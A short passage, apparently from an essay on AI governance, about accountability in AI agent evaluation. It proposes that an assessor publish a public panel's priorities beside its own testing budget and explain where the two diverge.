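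Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* listed what participants wanted but contained no promise to act on it. An assessor could promise beforehand to publish a panel's ranking beside its own testing budget and to explain every large difference between them. It needn't promise to obey the panel, which could be wrong about the facts.
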